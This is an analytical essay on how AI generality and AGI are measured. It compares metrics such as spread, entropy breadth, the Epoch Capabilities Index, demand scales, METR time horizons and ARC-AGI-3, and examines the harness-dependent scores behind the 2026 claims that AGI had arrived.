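Their metric starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality, Γ, is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread, S:

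Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 ÷ S

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones increases the spread.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4, with one unit for each level. A solves everything up to 2 and nothing above. Its capability is 2, the integral in the spread formula is also 2, and its spread is √(4 − 4) = 0. B solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 2, but the integral is 4, so its spread is √(8 − 4) = 2 and its generality is 0.5. The metric therefore separates the two systems as intended.

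Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a normalised version that runs from −1, for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks, to +1, for a perfectly sharp drop. An agent that succeeds equally often at every difficulty scores 0. The table adds system C, which solves only the two easier levels in B's two domains.

| System | Average | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
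| A | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, after the split | 67% | 2.67 | 1.89 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

Splitting mathematics makes B look more capable and slightly reduces its spread, but leaves its normalised generality at 0. In this respect, normalised generality is a better measure than the average. A more serious problem is that C scores as far more general than B, even though it works in the same two domains and does worse in both.

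This happens because the formula includes difficulty but not domains. C fails all the hard tasks, as we would expect of a weak system, so difficulty predicts its results well. This predictability is useful, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a fully general agent has it, because if it solves one task it also solves every easier one. But predictability from difficulty is not quite the same as breadth.

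### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to a wide range of existing data. These are some of the average results:

| Test | Subjects | Basis for difficulty | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 |
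| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | Results of the group | 0.74 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Results of a reference group | 0.91 |

These averages don't show that orangutans are more general than people. In the last two rows, a task counts as difficult if subjects did badly on it, which tends to make success fall neatly as difficulty rises. Defining difficulty this way also makes the measure depend on a population again.

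Comparisons within a test are more informative. On the letter series, which came from the C-test, two programs built around arithmetic progressions were among the most capable subjects but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series with that kind of pattern and failed easy series with other patterns. An average score would not show this difference. In the object recognition test, people were the most general group, ahead of the macaques and all six types of neural network, although the range of difficulties was narrow and there were only five macaques.

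Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also reanalysed the 2011 experiment in which people and a Q-learning program earned similar rewards, and found that the program was more general than the people. They still conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small and varied set of tests.

A low figure can also mean that the testers chose a poor measure of difficulty. In one test, rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most rats' success depended only weakly on how many smells they had to remember. This may be due less to a lack of generality in rats than to a wrong assumption that the task fills up a limited working memory. Among 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the more capable ones tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty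 but slightly more general under another.

### Breadth as entropy

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a measure of "intellectual breadth" in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). It applies to contexts, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. Each context has a weight, w, based on how likely the environment and the goal are, and the agent achieves the goal to some degree, v. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total gives the share, p, of the agent's success that comes from that context. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

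pᵢ = wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wⱼvⱼ

Breadth = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if all the success comes from one context, and highest if it is evenly spread. A gets a quarter of its success from each of the four domains, which gives 2 bits. B gets half from each of two, which gives 1 bit. Other ways of dividing up the same test give different results:

| What counts as a context | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains | 2 bits | 1 bit |
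| Six domains with equal weights | 2.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Six domains, with mathematics keeping its old total weight | 2.40 bits | 1.79 bits |
| Sixteen combinations of domain and level | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Keeping the total weight of mathematics fixed restored the tie in the averages, but the entropy still changes. The last row shows a worse problem for the measure. If every combination is its own context, A and B each succeed in eight contexts, so they are equally broad. Entropy therefore separates a generalist from a specialist only after someone has sorted the tasks into domains.

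Entropy also ignores how skilled the agent is. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time in all four domains gets 2 bits, the same as one that never fails. Goertzel measures overall performance separately, so this is deliberate, but it means neither figure is much use alone.

### What a general factor shows

Psychologists also study generality in a way that seems to avoid listing domains in advance. Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, can summarise these correlations as a single general factor, *g*, which accounts for much of the variation between people on typical sets of tests.

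This is good evidence that people who do better on one test tend to do better on many others, but weaker evidence of a single mental capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without such a capacity if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. One of the main disagreements between the realists and pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe is whether *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistical summary.

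In either case, *g* describes a population, not the breadth of any individual. If everyone solved every task, there would be no differences to analyse and so no general factor, although each person would be as broad as the test allowed. In a population of systems like B, all useless at chemistry and music but some better than others at both mathematics and law, factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though every system was a specialist.

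In the maze results, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, so there was no dominant general factor, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues still found that some individuals were very general. They also point out that test designers usually leave out items that everyone passes or everyone fails. Those items don't distinguish between people, but they do show how wide a range of tasks a person can do.

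Choosing a population of AI models is as much a problem for a general factor as for norms. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that adding enough copies of an unusual specialist would make all the other systems look unusual. Models also differ greatly in size and training. If more training improves nearly every score, the scores will correlate across models even if each skill depends on separate training data.

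Researchers have found such correlations. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

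*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites these two studies as a sign of how quickly the factors change when new models are added. The tests changed too, so the new models may not be the only reason.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reported a large general component in AI models' benchmark scores and a smaller one that distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. This profile is typical of Anthropic's Claude models, so the smaller component seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a basic division of the mind.

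### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks are hard to compare directly, because 60% on one may be more impressive than 90% on another. They also go out of date when models reach the top, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. The index is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats each score as the result of three numbers:

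expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and one three units above it about 95%.

A computer estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared through other models. If an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and a new one on 3 and 4, a third model tested on 2 and 3 links them.

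The calculation uses no human scores. The fit does not determine the zero point or the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 140 is therefore halfway between those two models and is unrelated to an IQ of 140. But the index depends on a pool of models and benchmarks, so new data can change the estimates for old models. People also write the benchmarks and choose which ones to include.

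The index measures level because the formula gives each model only one capability value. Suppose our four domains are four benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope. A scores 50% on each, while B scores 100% on two and 0% on the others. The capability value that best fits B predicts 50% on every benchmark, so A and B get the same index. The index doesn't show that this prediction fits A perfectly and B very poorly.

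Splitting mathematics into three benchmarks would raise B's index above A's, just as it raised B's average. A specialised model can therefore gain if Epoch adds several benchmarks in that model's speciality. This doesn't make the index a bad measure of overall progress, since in practice strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks. But we can't tell from a rising index whether models are becoming broader.

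### Scales for what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues take the opposite approach and give each model 18 scores. They start with the tasks, rating how much each question demands on 18 scales, all of which run from 0 to 5 or more:

- **General abilities:** 11 scales, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds.
- **Knowledge:** five scales, for natural, social, formal and applied sciences and for everyday knowledge.
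- **Other sources of difficulty:** two scales, for how unusual the question is and how long it takes.

A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of each level. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions on each scale and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the group averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. This shows that GPT-4o applied the descriptions much as the authors did, but it doesn't show that the scales are the right ones.

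A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. The calculation includes only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, so a failure on a logic question is less likely to be due to missing chemistry knowledge. On these scales, A's profile would be about (2, 2, 2, 2) and B's about (4, 4, 0, 0).

Such an ability doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, scored 62% on one set of natural science questions and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

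The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to the kind of task it contains. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, one DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another, because the second was much more demanding. The logic questions in a civil service exam depended heavily on knowledge of applied and social science. Anyone who measured breadth by counting differently named benchmarks could count one ability several times and miss others entirely. For example, only around 300 questions were useful for measuring understanding of other minds.

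Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two correlate in people or in current models. This is one of the better answers to the counting problem because it depends on what tasks require, not on who took the test. By this rule, algebra and geometry could share a scale for logical reasoning and still differ in their demands on spatial reasoning.

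But the rule sets no point at which to stop dividing abilities. Zhou and colleagues split metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into three scales and left social understanding as one. Averaging the 18 abilities would therefore count metacognition three times as much as social understanding. They avoid this by reporting the whole profile, so they have no single figure for breadth.

Predictive accuracy could help settle how many scales to use. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They measured the program's success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

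| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings matter most where the questions are least familiar, which is good evidence that they capture something general about the tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85 on unseen tasks and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks.

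The accuracy figures don't clearly favour 18 scales over a smaller number. Zhou and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version that 11 broader scales, or even six of the specific ones, predicted about as well as all 18. But in the 2026 version, they write that no subset or rival scheme comes close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The 2025 claim suggests that predictive accuracy alone may not be enough to determine how many abilities there are.

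The scales don't depend on a population of models, but their unit comes from people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can correctly answer a question at a given level, so about one in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary to graduate school. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule so that a 4 in logic would be comparable to a 4 in chemistry. Without a common unit, we couldn't say that A is equally good at everything.

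The 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Even so, the best of them answered a fair share of the level 5 questions correctly, and the researchers say the scales will need higher levels.

### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should aim at generality and drop the notion of intelligence. They think talk of intelligence combines three assumptions, of which they would keep only the first: that we want systems that can do many things, that some fixed set of tasks reveals intelligence, and that a real capacity underlies success on those tasks.

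Part of their evidence is that models that do well on the ARC puzzles are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They also found that puzzle scores were poor predictors of performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. These findings are a good reason not to choose a model by its puzzle scores, but they are weaker evidence on whether intelligence is real, since votes may also reflect style and a narrow program can be excellent at extracting names.

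Dhar and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single set of qualities suits all three sports. Dhar and colleagues conclude that generality needs neither a fixed set of tasks nor a hidden capacity. But the successful engineer knew all three sports in advance, so that engineer's robot might do no better than the others at tennis.

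Their definition of generality has a more basic problem. They first define it as a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks, which makes A and B equally general. A page or so later, they reject any evaluation that uses only the average, because it can't distinguish systems that fail on different tasks. They then turn to the 2021 metric, but write the spread as the variation of a system's successes around their average difficulty:

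S² = ∫ (h − average difficulty)² ψ(h) dh

This is a different formula, and it gives very different results:

| System | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 1.6 |
| Solves everything | 0 | 2.3 |
| Solves only the hardest level, in every domain | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Since a lower spread means more generality, the 2025 formula rates a system that solves everything as less general than B. It ranks the system that fails every easy task as the most general of the four. Dhar and colleagues could fix this by using the original formula, but their measure would still not account for domains.

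They also offer a proof that testing on more tasks gives a more accurate average. That is true, but they overstate how much it helps to ask more questions within each task. Suppose B can do half of all domains and we test it in two chosen at random. It will score 0%, 50% or 100%, however many questions we ask in each domain. The proof also assumes that the tasks are independent. When the testers split mathematics into three, they got three scores, but those scores were hardly independent evidence about B.

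The proposal has a practical advantage, because we can check which tasks a system does without settling whether it has some inner capacity called intelligence. But Dhar and colleagues still need a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", and somebody has to decide what the sample should represent. This kind of generality also gives full credit for stored answers. A lookup table covering all 16 combinations would get a perfect score, but it would fail if the testers added a fifth domain.

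## Current measures that use people as the yardstick

In the leading measures of 2025 and 2026, the sample of tasks mostly represents what people can do. Some measures use a list of human abilities. Others base their tasks, unit of measurement or pass mark on people, and several do more than one of these.

Nearly every part of the Turing test comes from people, including the conversation, the judge and the human competitor. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the test mostly measured how well it posed as a person.

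### Percentiles of skilled adults

Legg, who helped write the formula for universal intelligence, is also a co-author of *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that takes its pass marks from people. It rates a system separately on performance and on generality:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
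| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do, as a good measure should.

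The comparison group changes with the task. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That is sensible for English, but it makes "competent" a much higher standard for reading Sumerian, where the median adult who can do it is a specialist with years of training, than for writing an email. The paper also gives no list of tasks and leaves building a benchmark to later work.

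Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults, then place the system within the human distribution for each faculty. The resulting profile would show a poor memory even if the system's reasoning were excellent.

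Norm-referenced measures, like IQ, score a test-taker relative to a population. Using people as that population avoids having to decide which AI models to average over, and people change much more slowly than models do. But a percentile gives little information about how much better one test-taker is than another. A system that beats everyone in the sample could be slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better.

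### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of human test results. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points:

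| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The most useful entries are the two zeros for storing long-term memories. Ordinary benchmarks seldom test this ability because nearly every adult can remember next week what a colleague said today, but a list based on human abilities made the gap obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can disguise such a gap, for example by giving a model a very long working memory instead of a lasting one.

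"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and it would have a kind of amnesia. Weighting the abilities equally is also a judgment call, since the underlying theory doesn't imply that hearing matters as much as mathematics.

A deeper doubt is whether the list suits machines. Factor analysis finds the dimensions along which people differ, and a machine's abilities may not divide the same way. For example, the theory has no category for running a thousand copies of oneself and combining their results, because no person can do it. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a system can do what educated adults can, but it would not measure anything else the system can do.

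### Human time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses people to set the unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that were mostly about software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time))

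This formula is close to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that it uses human time instead of a fitted difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 15 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks. A horizon of an hour doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can reliably do whatever a person does in that time.

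Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A trend like this is easier to interpret than a rising index number, because most people know what a day's work is.

The unit, human time, depends on who does the task. On some issues in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. A horizon of ten hours measured against contractors could therefore be an hour or two measured against maintainers. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for some tasks. Copying out a long novel by hand takes a person weeks, but a computer can copy the file instantly. The tasks METR chose avoid such extreme cases, and human time predicted the models' average success on them quite well, but this may not hold for other kinds of work.

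The other limit is that measuring long horizons accurately requires paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on test tasks. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses economic value to select and weight the tasks, and human performance as the pass mark.

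This criterion is much closer than a puzzle score to what employers and governments want to know, but it has odd consequences as a definition of intelligence. Looking after children counts when nursery staff are paid to do it, but not when parents look after their own. Machines also change prices. If a system makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and the system gets less credit for being good at it.

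OpenAI's closest test is GDPval (2025), which covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons in September 2025, and OpenAI later reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

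These results concern well-specified documents, but much paid work consists of finding out what a client wants, noticing that the brief is wrong, or keeping a project going for months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample but a useful check on the higher figures.

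### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, describes the design of its ARC-AGI-3 test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test counts the actions a system takes, which is one part of the experience in Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency.

The test consists of 135 small video games that nobody has seen before. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but the player has to work out what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

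The designers tried to remove anything a player could know from culture. The games have no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". The games rely only on Core Knowledge, the ideas that people supposedly have from birth. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected any level, apart from some tutorials, that a player acting at random would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

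The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. A system can score slightly above 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%.

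The test counts only the model's moves, so the model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty. Counting moves rules out trying everything blindly, but it doesn't account for computation, energy or what the model learned before the test.

### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize included a game in the test only if at least two of them finished it.

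The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group, but few individuals would solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

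The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical person would set. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but found that a lucky early choice could make that baseline almost impossible to match.

On a forum, momom2 called the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their methods to produce it. The criticism is fair about the 100%, which follows from throwing out games that people couldn't solve. It is less fair about the AI score, because the best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and no reasonable change of baseline would have made that a good result.

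The screening also works against machines because it excludes games that programs can beat but people can't. The test can therefore show what people can do that programs can't, but not the reverse.

### One model, two scores

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow until the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

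The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task. A language model turns one text into another and keeps nothing afterwards. To play a game of several hundred moves, it needs a harness to send it each frame, pass on its actions and control how much of its earlier thinking it sees again. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model write notes to carry forward. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

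OpenAI had complained about this in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, compared with the official 7.8%, but those scores come from different sets of games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) gives the earlier score on the public games OpenAI used as 13.3%, so the improvement was threefold, not fivefold.

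The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

Both of Astra's scores came from a harness, including the lower one, 62.7%, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats only the higher one as suspect. If an agent is a way of choosing actions given everything observed so far, then Astra with notes and Astra with preserved reasoning are two agents that share the same weights. The weights alone have no score because they have no record of the game.

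The adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people played, since people remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A human version of the standard harness would wipe the player's memory after every move and leave only a notebook, and human scores would surely fall. But the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and deciding what to write down is a skill.

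Later models show the same gap. The standard scores in this table come from ARC Prize's September report and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher scores for the two Astra models and Gemini used a provider adapter. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify a harness, but it is too high to be the standard-harness score. Claude leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the higher scores, so which model comes first depends on the harness.

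But not every harness is acceptable. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested one that researchers had built around a few of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in such a system comes from the people who wrote the harness. Zeng and colleagues' harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them, reached about 99% on the public games. That result is harder to interpret because they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. A general memory that a company provides for every task is different from a strategy written for these games, though some harnesses will fall in between.

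The form of the observations may matter as well. People see coloured shapes, while models usually receive a grid of numbers. ARC Prize argued at launch that perception wasn't holding models back, since they could win through the same interface with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically with about a quarter fewer actions than the baseline. A grid can contain all the information and still make the important patterns hard to see, as when noughts and crosses is presented as a number game. But the format can't be the main reason Astra's two scores differ, because the frames were the same in both.

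### What Astra's result shows about efficiency

In an adapter run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so this comparison understates Astra's lead over the people ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

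Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own, and wrote plans as ordered lists of changes. This looks much more like working out how a game behaves than blind search.

By other measures, people were far more efficient. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. Training also makes it hard to say how new the games were to Astra. The private games were secret, but a company can generate millions of similar ones to train on, and ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier tests.

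### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", and later said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived."

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remarks as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era began with a particular phone. This charitable reading fits the word "era" much better than it fits "AGI has arrived", and no test available now could check the claim if it is read this way.

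The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, including the Turing test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, *Levels of AGI*, METR's time horizon and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

Astra's results vary widely across benchmarks. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. These results show that its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 was not typical, but they don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, because the percentages aren't on a common scale.

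The society also separates what Astra did from what OpenAI's systems did together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Counting the proof as Astra's would credit it with another system's work, which is a larger version of the confusion over harnesses.

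The obvious standard for Brockman's claim is OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Hong's test two months later included Astra's successor, which didn't meet the standard for an employee. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that Astra met OpenAI's definition. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most impressive figure, said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because the test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

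The claim came years late by other definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, which were general even when they were barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the entropy measure of breadth, called the human level "an arbitrary point". Both treat generality as separate from level of ability, while much of the industry uses "AGI" to mean high generality and high ability together, so people could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

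### After a system passes

What a human yardstick can still measure depends on which part of it came from people:

| Measure | Taken from people | What happens at the top |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Tasks and pass marks | No level above "better than everyone" |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Abilities and percentiles | No distinction among systems above the whole sample |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Abilities, tasks and pass mark | Stops at 100% |
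| Time horizon | Tasks and unit | Continues while people can finish longer tasks |
| GDPval | Tasks, rivals and judges | Stops when judges always prefer the machine |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tasks and baseline | Stops at 100% |

A pass mark is most informative when a system first reaches it. A difference between 99.1% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is almost no evidence of which model is more capable. The test can still separate weaker systems. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in November 2026 and only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

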